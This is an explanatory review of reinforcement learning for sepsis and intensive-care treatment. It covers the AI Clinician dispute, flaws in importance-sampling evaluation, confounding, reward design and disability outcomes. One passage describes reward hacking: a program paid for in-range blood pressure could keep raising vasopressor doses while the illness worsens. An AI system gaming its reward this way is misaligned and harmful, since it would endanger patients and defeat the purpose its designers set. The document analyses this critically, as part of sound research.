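*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out an odd result in the AI Clinician paper. Komorowski's team had scored two other policies for comparison, one that chose doses at random and a zero-drug policy that never gave fluid or vasopressor. In most of the 500 models, the zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians. Taken literally, this means that patients with sepsis would do better with neither treatment. Jeter's team concluded that something was wrong with either the model or the evaluation.

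Komorowski and colleagues replied that evaluating a zero-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same flaw, because the system's recommendations were very different from no treatment. They argued that if a bias towards healthy patients had been strong, the system would have recommended no drugs for almost everyone.

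The reply explains the odd score well and is right that the AI Clinician does not amount to a no-treatment policy. But by that explanation, this method can give a high score to a policy that would kill patients. The weights could correct the problem only if the data included enough very sick patients who went untreated, and hospitals leave few such patients untreated. The AI Clinician's score could have a milder form of the same flaw, even with nonzero doses, if the patients who happened to receive the recommended doses were healthier than their records show.

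Jeter's team also tried to rebuild the system. They used the records of 5,366 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy scored about 40, which corresponds to roughly 30% mortality without discounting. But for one patient they examined, the policy recommended no treatment for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, while the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the target of 65 mm Hg.

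The critics blamed importance sampling, arguing that if the policy departs from what clinicians did for the sickest patients, those patients get almost no weight, and the policy is not penalized for bad advice in hard cases. This account confuses learning with evaluation, because the AI Clinician learned its doses by policy iteration, which does not use importance sampling. However, the AI Clinician team used importance sampling to select the best of its 500 models, so a bias in the scores could have influenced which policy it chose.

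Komorowski's team answered most of the other criticisms as well:

| Issue | Jeter and colleagues | Komorowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt model | It scores well but ignores low blood pressure | It is a different model on a fraction of the data, and its patients all received both drugs, which removes the hard decision of whether to start |
| The single patient | The policy withheld treatment during low pressure | One hand-picked patient proves nothing, and the real clinicians also tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours |
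| Importance sampling | The system gets no grade on hard cases | Where the policy and clinicians disagree, the data say little about either, and nothing indicates that the method favours the least sick |
| Fit of the model | The paper gives no evidence that the estimated transitions match the data | Simulated patients died at almost the same rate as real ones (22.47% against 22.5%) |
| Four-hour steps | They hide sudden drops in pressure and the response to them | They are coarse, but a first compromise with the available data |
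| Patients without vasopressors | Nearly two-thirds never received one, so they had no need of the system | This assumes that clinicians were always right to withhold them |
| Explaining the advice | The analysis of important variables explains no individual dose | True, but it was meant to compare the two policies overall |
| Test data | The figures imply an absurd sepsis rate of 83.5% | That leaves out 901,383 patients without sepsis, and the rate with them is about 10.4% |

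Several of these replies succeed. The rebuilt model used different patients and shorter steps, so its failures can't count as failures of the AI Clinician, and the sepsis rate was a miscalculation. For the single patient, however, Komorowski's team suggested that "external factors" most probably explained why the clinicians had tolerated such a low pressure. That is a fair reading of the case, but critics of such records worry about exactly this kind of factor, one that influenced treatment and is missing from the data.

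The simulation does not rule out bad confounding either, because a badly confounded model can still reproduce the results of past care. It generated 2.5 million artificial patient records under the clinicians' policy, and their average length was also close to the real one (14.51 steps against 14.42). In the invented example, half of the patients received each dose, so a simulation of the clinicians would predict (18% + 33.6%) ÷ 2 = 25.8% mortality, which is exactly right even though the model is wrong about which dose is better. The test shows that the model describes past care accurately, but the system needs accurate predictions of what would happen under different care.

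The two teams also disagreed about access to the code. Jeter's team asked for it in October 2018 and wrote in February 2019 that it was still unavailable. Komorowski's team said that the code had gone online in January and that they had told everyone who had asked. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page now links to the code and lists the patients used, but the eRI database is not publicly available in full, according to the page. Outside researchers can therefore rebuild the model from MIMIC-III, but they can't freely repeat the test that produced the score of 84.5.

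### When random doses outscore doctors

The zero-drug result might have been peculiar to one system. Luo and colleagues looked for similar failures on a larger scale, again with MIMIC-III sepsis patients. They compared ten policies: four from reinforcement-learning algorithms, one from a program trained to imitate clinicians, and five from naive rules, such as random doses, no drugs or the maximum dose for everyone. They scored each policy on nine measures, in 13 patient groups and under three rewards, with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

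Under a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside score of how ill a patient is, the clinicians' actual result was −4.39; numbers closer to zero are better. Weighted importance sampling estimated −3.84 for random dosing, which was better than the clinicians and three of the four reinforcement-learning policies. A second method, doubly robust estimation, combines importance sampling with a model of expected rewards and should tolerate errors in one of the two. It estimated −0.19 for giving everyone the maximum dose, the second-best score of the ten.

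Luo's team uses such results to test the evaluation method, not the policies. Doctors should outperform random doses, so a method that ranks random doses higher is probably unreliable. The researchers traced part of the problem to the weights. The largest weights belong to patients whose doses clinicians would rarely give, and the estimated probabilities of those doses are the least accurate. Estimating a probability as 1% when it is really 2% doubles the weight. A standard correction to the probabilities did not solve this, and it made some of the largest weights even larger.

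Some results favored reinforcement learning. Under the mortality-only reward, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones across the whole test set. One learned policy also did better than imitation of clinicians on nearly every measure among patients who were recovering quickly but whose condition fluctuated. Luo's team sees promise in the approach but wants every study to include naive policies and imitation as a basic check. No algorithm was best under all three rewards, so a claim of superiority based on one reward and one method of evaluation is hard to trust.

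### Testing for hidden confounding, and allowing for it

Medical statisticians have long used tests for confounding that reinforcement-learning researchers mostly ignore. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied one of these tests to sepsis data prepared like the AI Clinician's. They estimated how likely clinicians were to give each dose to each patient, then used those probabilities to reweight the patients. Reweighting should make groups that received different sequences of doses similar in their recorded characteristics. If the groups still differ, either the estimated probabilities are wrong or a confounder is missing.

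They concluded that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the test itself becomes unreliable over so many steps. The second possibility is serious because the reweighted figures become very variable as records lengthen. In either case, they argue, nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust. They built their own estimates of clinicians' behaviour and did not use the AI Clinician's 750 states, so their findings apply to the general approach but do not test that system directly. They describe balance as necessary but not sufficient for a valid conclusion, so a better result would not have been enough to validate the studies.

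Another approach is to accept that hidden confounders exist and calculate how much they could distort the estimate of a policy's value. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly a hidden factor might influence treatment, and the method returns a range of values for the policy instead of a single number. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that the estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding if this range is narrow, but that hidden factors could account for the whole apparent effect if it is wide.

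In the invented example, clinicians gave the low dose to half of the patients, so the odds of receiving it were even. Suppose the analyst allows for a hidden factor that makes those odds up to four times higher or lower, which is exactly how strongly severity affects them in the example. The 90 deaths among 500 low-dose patients are then compatible with a mortality of 11% to 45% if everyone received the low dose. For the high dose, the range is 21% to 59%. The true figures, 30% and 24%, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the analyst could not justify recommending either dose.

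In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate the tightest such range and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result. They warn that standard methods, which assume no hidden confounding, can produce harmful policies. Their method still depends on the limit the analyst sets, which the data can't supply. For sepsis, someone would have to judge how much an experienced nurse or doctor knows about a patient that the 48 variables don't show.

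### Other hospitals and other years

According to the 2019 guidelines, a learned policy may fail at a different hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change. Testing the AI Clinician on data from other hospitals addressed part of this concern, and most later systems have not had as strong a test. But such tests don't address confounding by severity. Clinicians everywhere give sicker patients more treatment, so the same bias can appear in every database and look like confirmation of the policy.

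More recent work tries to learn policies that work across different groups of patients. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) divided 24,719 sepsis records into six sources and learned when to give no fluid, a small amount or a large amount. All six sources come from MIMIC-IV, which covers a single hospital, so they provide limited evidence about how well the policy would transfer to others. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses hidden confounders and a change of setting together, but its model covers only one decision, and a sepsis policy may have to make 18 in a row.

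A more modest response is to stay close to what clinicians already do, as Gottesman and colleagues recommended. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds its candidate policies from a model that imitates clinicians. For sepsis, it also uses only the first 24 hours of data instead of 72, which cuts the number of steps from 18 to 6. At 70% agreement per step, about 12% of patients would then match the policy throughout, compared with 0.16% with 18 steps, so the evaluation can draw on many more patients. However, the policy makes no recommendations after the first day, and because it departs so little from current practice, it has less room to reduce deaths.

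## The case for rewarding physiology during treatment

Other researchers accept learning from hospital records but object to a reward given only at the end of the stay. They want to give the program a process reward at each step, for changes in measurements such as blood pressure, lactate or the SOFA score. Some add it to the reward for survival, and others use it instead.

### Why one outcome per patient is a weak signal

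A mortality-only reward gives the program one yes-or-no result after as many as 18 decisions. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) points out that this makes it hard to tell which decision was responsible. Noise in individual outcomes makes it harder still, and *medR* warns of "superstitious learning", in which a program attributes outcomes to doses that made no difference.

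Suppose that 80% of patients in a given state survive on one dose and 82% on another. A randomized trial would need about 6,000 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI Clinician had an average of about ten recorded steps for each combination of state and dose. The Bellman equation combines the later outcomes of all patients who reach the same next state, but this only partly makes up for the shortage of data. If the better dose also changed a blood test result by half a standard deviation, a trial would have the same chance of detecting that change with about 63 patients on each dose.

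A longer delay adds more noise, because more things happen to the patient that the doses did not cause. *medR* therefore measures survival at discharge from intensive care. It argues that a program penalized for a death 60 days later may wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. But in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort, measuring survival at discharge would have excluded at least two in five of the 90-day deaths from the reward.

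### Rewards from SOFA, lactate and predicted risk

In May 2017, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues published *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. Their program earned +15 if the patient survived the hospital stay, −15 if the patient died, and nothing before that. In November, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, the same group kept the ±15 and added a reward at every earlier four-hour step:

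r = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 points in a step. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 and lactate falls from 4 to 3, the reward is 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77. The one-unit fall in lactate is worth as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale. Raghu and colleagues explain that they kept these rewards small so that they would not outweigh the ±15, but they give no clinical reason for weighting lactate so heavily against SOFA. They also wanted to penalize high SOFA scores, but the formula subtracts the same 0.025 whether a patient's score stays at 3 or at 15.

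The extra feedback did not produce sensible advice for the sickest patients. When SOFA was above 15, physicians often gave vasopressors, but the learned policy differed from their practice. Raghu's team attributed this to the small number of such records and advised against relying on the policy in these cases. Riachi and colleagues cite another explanation from Gottesman's team. Severe sepsis appeared in the records almost only with aggressive treatment and poor rewards, so the program could not learn that withholding treatment would have been worse. Mortality-only systems are limited by the same gap in the records.

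Peng and colleagues dropped the survival reward altogether. They first trained a network to estimate the probability f that a patient would die, using only the current measurements. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death between one observation, o, and the next, o′:

r = log[f(o) ÷ (1 − f(o))] − log[f(o′) ÷ (1 − f(o′))]

A fall in predicted risk from 20% to 10%, for example, earns 0.81. Log-odds spread out the predicted probabilities, which vary over a fairly small range. Without discounting, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign when the rewards are added up, so they cancel:

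total reward = (log-odds at the first observation) − (log-odds at the last observation)

Treatment can't change the first observation, so the best policy is the one that makes the patient look safest at the last. The discount factor of 0.99 adds a small bonus for looking safe earlier in the stay. Actual deaths affect the reward only through the data used to train the predictor, so a patient who dies after reassuring final readings counts as a success. The predictor classified 73.1% of test cases correctly.

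Peng's team also made this choice because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself. On their own measure, physicians scored 3.76 and the combined policy scored 5.03 or 5.72, depending on how the team set up the estimate. These figures measure predicted risk, so they do not translate directly into lives saved.

A simpler design rewards blood pressure directly, for instance with +1 whenever mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mm Hg. *medR* cites this rule as an example of one that invites reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A program could keep the pressure in range by giving more and more vasopressor while the underlying illness got no better.

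### When an added reward changes the best policy

A designer who cares about survival may still want to add feedback along the way. Riachi and colleagues describe a form of extra reward, derived by Ng and colleagues in 1999, that does this without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called a *potential*, that scores how good each state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

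F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a stay of T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in the same way as Peng's log-odds:

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If Φ is zero once the stay ends, only −Φ(first state) remains. Every policy starts from the same patients, so this term changes every policy's value by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

Two invented treatments show what goes wrong without this form. Survival earns +15, death earns −15, and there is no discounting. Treatment A keeps blood pressure in range for all 18 steps, and 70% of patients survive. Treatment B keeps it in range for 9 steps, and 80% survive. With +1 for each step in range:

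- treatment A: 18 + 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 15 = 24
- treatment B: 9 + 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 18

The program picks A, which kills more patients. Now let Φ be 1 when the pressure is in range, and 0 when it is out of range or the stay is over. If every patient arrives with low pressure, the extra rewards add up to zero. Treatment A is worth 6 and treatment B is worth 9, so the program picks B.

Riachi and colleagues observe that neither Raghu's reward nor Peng's has the required form. In Raghu's formula, rises and falls in lactate don't always cancel, because tanh levels off. If lactate rises by 4 units in one step, the program loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, the program gains 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the program is 4.1 points ahead. Peng's reward does cancel when there is no discounting, but it isn't added to a survival reward. If Peng's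 team had set the potential to zero after the last step, every policy would have earned the same total, and the program could not have learned which policy was better.

According to Riachi and colleagues, potential-based shaping can help a program learn from less experience if the designer chooses Φ well. Shaping can't add information about which doses save lives. The AI Clinician solves the Bellman equation exactly for its 750 states, so this kind of reward wouldn't change its recommendations. A process reward can change them only by changing the goal. The designer then accepts a somewhat wrong goal because the program can estimate it from far fewer patients. How worthwhile this is depends on how closely the measurement tracks survival.

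### The dispute over blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician in 2019, thought its reward should have accounted for blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes or hours, and a reward that leaves it out does not capture this effect. The group proposed systems that respond quickly when blood pressure drops.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that avoiding low blood pressure is an important part of treating sepsis, but replied that nobody knows the best pressure for a given patient and that the target probably varies between patients and over time. In their view, a system that restores pressure quickly would only automate existing guidelines, without settling who needs vasopressors, when to start them or how to balance them against fluid. They gave the example of clinicians who try to improve blood pressure and urine output with repeated,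 often excessive, doses of fluid, which may harm the patient's organs in the long run.

They also cited randomized trials from 2000 to 2016 as evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. For blood pressure, this claim is stronger than their own summary a few lines earlier, where they wrote that trials of different pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality. This suggests that aiming higher does not help, which is a good reason not to reward ever higher pressure, but it does not show that aiming higher increases mortality. Such trials also can't show whether it is safe to leave a pressure of 50 mm Hg untreated, since both groups are treated towards a target.

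The reply is therefore convincing against a reward that treats a better reading as a success in itself, but weaker against one that penalizes only dangerously low pressure. In 2019 Komorowski's team cited a trial that was then testing lower targets in some patients, but the 2026 international guideline still recommends 65 mm Hg as the starting point. A designer could use that figure in a potential function and keep survival as the goal, which would meet part of Jeter's objection without treating blood pressure as a substitute for survival.

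### How far the policy depends on the designer's choices

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much a learned sepsis policy changes when its designer makes a different but reasonable choice. They used data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients and a process reward like Peng's, based on the predicted risk of death within 30 days. Their standard version used one-hour steps and a neural network that summarizes the patient's history. They changed one design choice at a time and counted how often the policy recommended each dose.

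| Version | Steps with a vasopressor, learned policy | Steps with a vasopressor, physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 16% |
| Past treatment left out of the state | 100% | 16% |
| Four-hour steps | 71% | 26% |
| Another common type of network for the history | 77% | 16% |
| Different random starting points only | 52% to 73% | 16% |

The 100% probably arose because a program with no information about earlier doses overestimates the benefit of further treatment for patients who have already had too much. The differences between random starting points are more worrying, because nothing about the patients or the goal had changed. The policies had similar estimated values, so the evaluation could not show which was better.

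Lu and colleagues also found that their policies recommended vasopressors for patients with SOFA scores below 5 about five to seven times as often as physicians gave them. The policies rarely recommended the maximum doses that physicians commonly gave the sickest patients. The researchers suspected that the program had not properly accounted for severity, and a process reward does not remove that problem.

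In a further test, the team replaced the process reward with a long-term one. For patients who lived at least a year after admission, the reward was log(1 + (M − Y) ÷ C), where M is the worst possible SOFA score, Y is the score at the end of the stay, and C controls how much that score counts. For patients who died sooner, it was log(1 + H ÷ 8,760), where H is the number of hours they survived and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At every value of C tested, the policy recommended high fluid doses more often than under the process reward. With C at 100, it recommended the top fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 13% under the process reward. The recommendations also varied more from one random starting point to another.

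These results fit the claim that distant outcomes are harder to learn from, but they do not test a mortality-only reward. The long-term reward mixes survival time with SOFA, and the published formula gives some worse outcomes higher rewards. With C at 100, a patient who lives past a year with a perfect final SOFA score earns 0.22, while one who dies after 11 months earns 0.65. The team also stopped training the long-term policies after 15,000 steps to prevent overfitting, but trained the others for 100,000, which may explain some of the difference in results between the rewards.

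### Using mortality to judge the reward

*medR* (February 2026) used mortality only to choose between candidate rewards, not as the reward for training.

A language model first picks the measurements that matter for a disease, using summary statistics from the database, and clinicians check its choices. The model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code. Each has the form

R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of the dose)

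The potential Φ is higher when measurements are closer to healthy values. In an example for sepsis, blood pressure contributes most at 75 mm Hg, about 86% as much at 65 and 38% as much at 50. Older readings count for less, with a 12-hour-old measurement given about 14% of the weight of a fresh one. A dose penalty, scaled by λ, discourages heavy treatment that brings no benefit. Φ also shrinks as the stay goes on, which the team says forces the program to stabilize patients early. But the intermediate potentials cancel here too, so the total reward depends only on the first and last states and the dose penalties. Early stabilization therefore earns nothing extra unless it also shortens the record or reduces later doses.

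To choose among the candidates, the team checks whether the total reward for each past patient rises with an outcome score, the freshness of the data, and improvement in health relative to the dose. The outcome score is 1 point for survival plus the share of steps at which SOFA stayed close to its admission value. As printed, the second part treats a large improvement in SOFA the same as a large deterioration, which is hard to justify.

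The team compared the resulting policies with others on three tasks, using data from 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. All the policies for a task used the same learning method, so only the reward differed. The scores below come from weighted importance sampling, and those closer to zero are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
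|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' actual treatment) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Survival only (±100) | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Process only (SOFA for sepsis) | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Survival and process | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| *medR* (GPT-4 version) | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

In sepsis, the survival-only policy did far worse than the policies with a process reward. Most of the gain came from using any process reward, since the confidence intervals for *medR* and the plain SOFA reward overlap. In dialysis, *medR* and the survival-only policy performed nearly the same, with confidence intervals more than 30 points wide. *medR* had a clear lead only in ventilation.

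However, the scores are based on rewards that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated so that the team could compare all the policies on one scale. If those rewards gave credit for things other than survival, the survival-only policy was at a disadvantage. A low score means that a policy did poorly by DeepSeek-R1's standards, not necessarily that more patients would die under it. The comparison also relies on old records, so it has the usual problems of confounding.

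A second measure was how often each policy agreed with the treatment surviving patients received. In sepsis, agreement was 25.4% for survival only, 27.5% for SOFA and 27.7% for *medR*. The team takes higher agreement as a sign of better advice. This assumes that surviving patients received good treatment, but the case against mortality as a reward rests on the fact that many patients survive poor treatment.

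The plain process rewards in the study did not track mortality well, and *medR* calls it dangerous to use them as a secondary goal. It suggests that rewards combining survival with bonuses for stability may encourage a program to keep patients stable without moving them towards discharge.

### What happens when the reward leaves out death

Short-term rewards have also been tested in pain relief. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on records from MIMIC-IV. Their dataset covered 47,144 intensive-care stays, a fifth of which they kept for testing. Every hour, each policy recommends doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. One policy was rewarded only for lower reported pain. The other was also penalized if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge.

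The researchers gave each test patient an agreement score for each policy, which is 1 minus the average gap between the clinicians' doses and the policy's, with each gap measured as a fraction of the highest recorded dose of that drug. They then compared agreement with mortality using a rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no consistent trend. Higher agreement went with higher mortality for the pain-only policy (ρ = 0.119) and lower mortality for the joint policy (ρ = −0.316). It also went with less pain for both policies, more strongly for the joint one. The researchers did not estimate how many patients would survive under either policy.

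The policies differed most for patients with many chronic illnesses. The pain-only policy tended to give these patients more opioids and less propofol, while the joint policy did the reverse. For one patient with a very high illness score, the joint policy's lower opioid doses were consistent with guidelines for fragile patients.

This pattern is a plausible sign that the pain-only reward is dangerous, but it could also appear if the doses had no effect on survival. The pain-only policy's doses resembled those that clinicians gave to patients with more chronic illnesses, who die more often anyway. The joint policy learned to avoid doses that had often preceded death, so its recommended doses could simply resemble those given to healthier patients. In the earlier invented example of hidden severity, patients whose doses matched a low-dose policy would die less often, even though the low dose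 was worse for everyone. The p-values in the sedation study (below 0.0001) make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out differences in how sick the patients were. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and say that they show associations, not causes.

The study still gives designers a reason to check how a short-term reward affects mortality before they trust it. It also shows that combining survival with another goal requires deciding how much each matters. In the joint reward, one death counts as much as ten entire stays at the highest level of pain. The researchers required death to outweigh pain, but they report choosing the final settings based on the networks' performance on validation data. They do not report asking patients or clinicians whether ten to one was the right ratio.

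## The case for counting disability and the burden of treatment

The joint reward in the sedation study explicitly counted one death as equal to ten stays at the highest level of pain. A mortality-only reward also weighs death against other harms, but its designer never has to state the weights. It gives the same +100 for every survivor, whether she goes back to work or can no longer feed herself. Even the smallest gain in survival therefore outweighs any amount of disability, pain or time on machines.

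### What it means to score every survivor the same

Take two invented treatments, each given to 100 patients:

| | Independent survivors | Severely disabled survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 25 | 35 |

With rewards of ±100 and no discounting, A has an expected reward of 60 − 40 = 20 and B has an expected reward of 65 − 35 = 30, so the program picks B. It would pick B even if B saved only one more patient in 10,000 than A and left every survivor severely disabled.

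Now give death a score of 0, independent survival a score of 1, and survival with severe disability a score of w:

- treatment A: 0.60
- treatment B: 0.40 + 0.25w

B has five fewer deaths than A, but also 20 fewer independent survivors. It is better only if 0.25w is more than 0.20, so w must exceed 0.8. Anyone who prefers B must therefore believe that severe disability removes less than a fifth of the value of surviving. A mortality-only reward sets w to 1, so disability removes none of that value. People might instead choose 0.9 or 0.5, and those who consider some conditions worse than death would choose a negative number for those conditions.

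A designer could also count the burden of treatment by subtracting a small amount for each day on a ventilator. A mortality-only reward sets that amount to zero. The AI Clinician's records end after three days at most, so the reward is the same for two patients alive at day 90, even if one spent the month after the records ended on a ventilator and the other was breathing unaided on day four.

### How survivors of sepsis live afterwards

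The choice of w would hardly matter if few survivors were disabled. Some of the best evidence comes from a survey that interviews a representative sample of older Americans every two years, because it includes interviews from before people fell ill. In *Long-term Cognitive Impairment and Functional Disability Among Survivors of Severe Sepsis*, Iwashyna, Ely and colleagues (2010) used this survey to follow 516 survivors, with an average age of 77, for up to eight years. The share with moderate or severe cognitive impairment rose from 6.1% at the last interview before sepsis to 16.7% at the first one after it. Those who had needed little or no help beforehand developed about 1.5 new limitations on a list of 11 everyday activities, such as dressing, walking and managing money. Survivors of other hospital stays developed fewer than 0.5, and their cognition showed no clear change.

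None of those other hospital stays involved intensive care, so the difference could come from critical illness in general. In *Comparison of 6-month outcomes of sepsis versus non-sepsis critically ill patients*, Hodgson, Higgins and colleagues (2022) studied 888 Australian patients who had spent more than a day on a ventilator. Within six months, 35.5% of those with sepsis had died, compared with 20.1% of the others. But new disability was about equally common among the survivors they interviewed (39.6% with sepsis and 35.3% without), and the gap disappeared after adjustment for other differences. About 41% of the sepsis survivors they asked recalled having a disability before admission, so not all the disability seen after sepsis is new.

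For a reward function, the cause of the disability matters less than how common it is and whether treatment can change it. *Functional dependence following intensive care unit-treated sepsis* (Fleischmann-Struzek, Born and colleagues, 2024) tracked 753 survivors from five German centres for three years. About 30% regained their independence, 25% were dependent on others and 45% died. Difficulty with even one of ten daily activities counted as dependence, so many of the dependent survivors were less disabled than the 25 in treatment B. Of the 330 people interviewed at three years, 91% reported a new physical problem since their sepsis, 58% a cognitive one and 41% a psychological one. Muscle weakness was the most common physical complaint. The study had no comparison group, and a single self-reported symptom counted as an impairment.

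In *One-year outcomes in sepsis*, Liu, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) enrolled 339 patients from 21 Japanese intensive care units, excluding anyone who could not walk independently before admission. After a year, 37% had died, and 45% of the survivors had a physical, cognitive or mental impairment. Of the survivors who had held a job beforehand, only 44% were working.

The most recent and smallest of these cohorts comes from *Sepsis accelerates frailty and functional decline in older adults* (López-Cruz, García-Giménez and colleagues, 2026), which matched 30 Spanish patients with sepsis to 30 who had the same kind of infection without sepsis. Most of them never needed intensive care. After a year, frailty had worsened in 10 of the 24 sepsis patients still in the study and in 2 of the 26 remaining patients without sepsis. The groups did not differ clearly in basic activities such as washing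 and eating. A few patients could change the result in a study this small, but its direction matches that of the American study.

*Neuropsychological Outcome of Critically Ill Patients with Severe Infection* summarizes Pandharipande and colleagues' large study of intensive-care survivors with and without sepsis. Three months after discharge, 40% had cognitive scores worse than those typical of moderate traumatic brain injury, and younger patients had deficits as well as older ones.

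These cohorts show that disability is common, but none compared doses of fluid or vasopressor, so they can't show how much disability a different dosing policy would prevent.

High doses can also cause lasting harm directly, though. Too much of a vasopressor can starve the fingers, toes or bowel of blood, and some patients lose fingers or toes as a result. Norepinephrine can also disturb the heart's rhythm, and it can kill the surrounding skin if it leaks from a vein. Excess fluid can keep a patient on a ventilator for longer and make the kidneys and bowel swell. Gottesman and colleagues mention long-term harm from excessive vasopressor doses in their 2019 guidelines. A reward for survival alone reflects these injuries only when they kill, so the agent still receives +100 for a survivor who has lost several fingers.

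### How intensive-care trials count more than death

Clinical trial researchers faced this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did, and they often use outcomes that combine survival with other measures. For each combined outcome, they have to decide how to score death relative to the other results.

| Outcome | How a death scores | What the total can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Organ-support-free days, often counted to day 21 | Usually −1, one point below a survivor who stayed on support throughout | More deaths, if the survivors come off machines sooner; any disability after that |
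| Days alive and out of hospital, often counted to day 90 | Zero for every day after death; some versions give zero for the whole period | Whether lost days came from deaths or long stays; days in a nursing home may count in full |
| Quality-of-life score, such as EQ-5D | 0, with full health at 1, if the analysis includes the dead | Deaths, if the analysis covers only survivors |
| Death or disability | The same as disability | Which of the two changed |

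Organ-support-free days rank death last, but that does not make death decisive. Suppose that 80% of patients survive on one treatment, with 15 support-free days each, and 75% survive on another, with 17 days each. If a death scores −1, the averages are:

- first treatment: 0.80 × 15 − 0.20 = 11.8
- second treatment: 0.75 × 17 − 0.25 = 12.5

The second treatment looks better even though five more patients in every hundred die. Comparing ranks instead of averages also favors the second treatment, because every patient who survives it ranks above everyone who had the first.

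A median can hide deaths altogether. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, the two groups had the same median number of days alive and out of hospital. Fewer than a fifth of the patients died, so the median patient was a survivor, and the median could not reveal a modest difference in mortality.

Researchers have good reason to combine death with disability, because if they measure disability only in survivors, a treatment under which the frailest patients die can appear to improve function. Liu, Watanabe and colleagues chose death or impairment as their main outcome for this reason. The combined rate was 64% at six months and 65% at twelve, but the proportion who had died rose from about 32% to 37%, while the proportion living with an impairment fell from about 32% to 28%. Some of that fall reflects recovery, and some may reflect the deaths of impaired patients.

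Hodgson and colleagues found that 68.9% of patients with sepsis and 54.0% of the others had died or acquired a new disability. Deaths accounted for almost all of the gap. Missing interviews distort both figures. In the sepsis group, all deaths were known, but new disability could be measured in only 106 of the 182 survivors, and the calculation leaves out the rest. If the missing survivors had the same rate of new disability as those interviewed, the combined figures would be about 61% and 48%.

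The review *Cognitive Health and Quality of Life After Surviving Sepsis* cites a cohort in which 52.2% of 209 patients were severely disabled or dead within a year, and compares this with the 18.1% who were severely disabled before admission. The comparison can't show how much disability increased, because the 52.2% includes deaths.

In the example of treatments A and B, counting death and disability as equally bad sets w to 0, so treatment A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40. Mortality alone and "death or disability" are therefore opposite extremes, and a designer who uses either one doesn't have to choose a value of w in between.

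A quality-of-life score supplies such a number. In the Australian study, survivors' EQ-5D scores averaged about 0.7 at six months, whether or not they had had sepsis. That average includes people with no disability, so a score for severe disability alone would be lower. Even a score of 0.7 would favour A, by 0.60 to 0.575.

### Treatment rules learned from wider rewards

In principle, a learning program can maximize any of these outcomes. The 2020 review by Liu and colleagues raises the possibility, without citing an experiment, that a program that maximizes survival would recommend different treatments from one that maximizes neurological outcome. The systems built so far mostly count burdens that staff can measure during the stay, so their rewards closely resemble the process rewards for physiology.

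Prasad and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to decide when to take patients off a ventilator. Every ten minutes, the program chose whether to continue ventilation. It lost reward for each additional hour on the machine and gained reward if vital signs and laboratory results stayed steady after the tube came out. The second term discouraged removing the tube too soon. Both considerations came from an existing hospital protocol.

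In 2019, Yu and colleagues tried to infer reward weights from what clinicians did. Their reward for ventilation and sedation had seven weights, covering vital signs, hours on the ventilator, and successful and failed removals of the tube. Riachi and colleagues report that the inferred weights were very different from seven equal weights, yet the policies based on the two sets behaved almost identically. They matched clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% and 99.7% of the time, and their sedative doses 54.2% and 53.5% of the time. Riachi's team suggests the goals may be correlated, since a failed removal disturbs the vital signs and leads to more hours on the ventilator.

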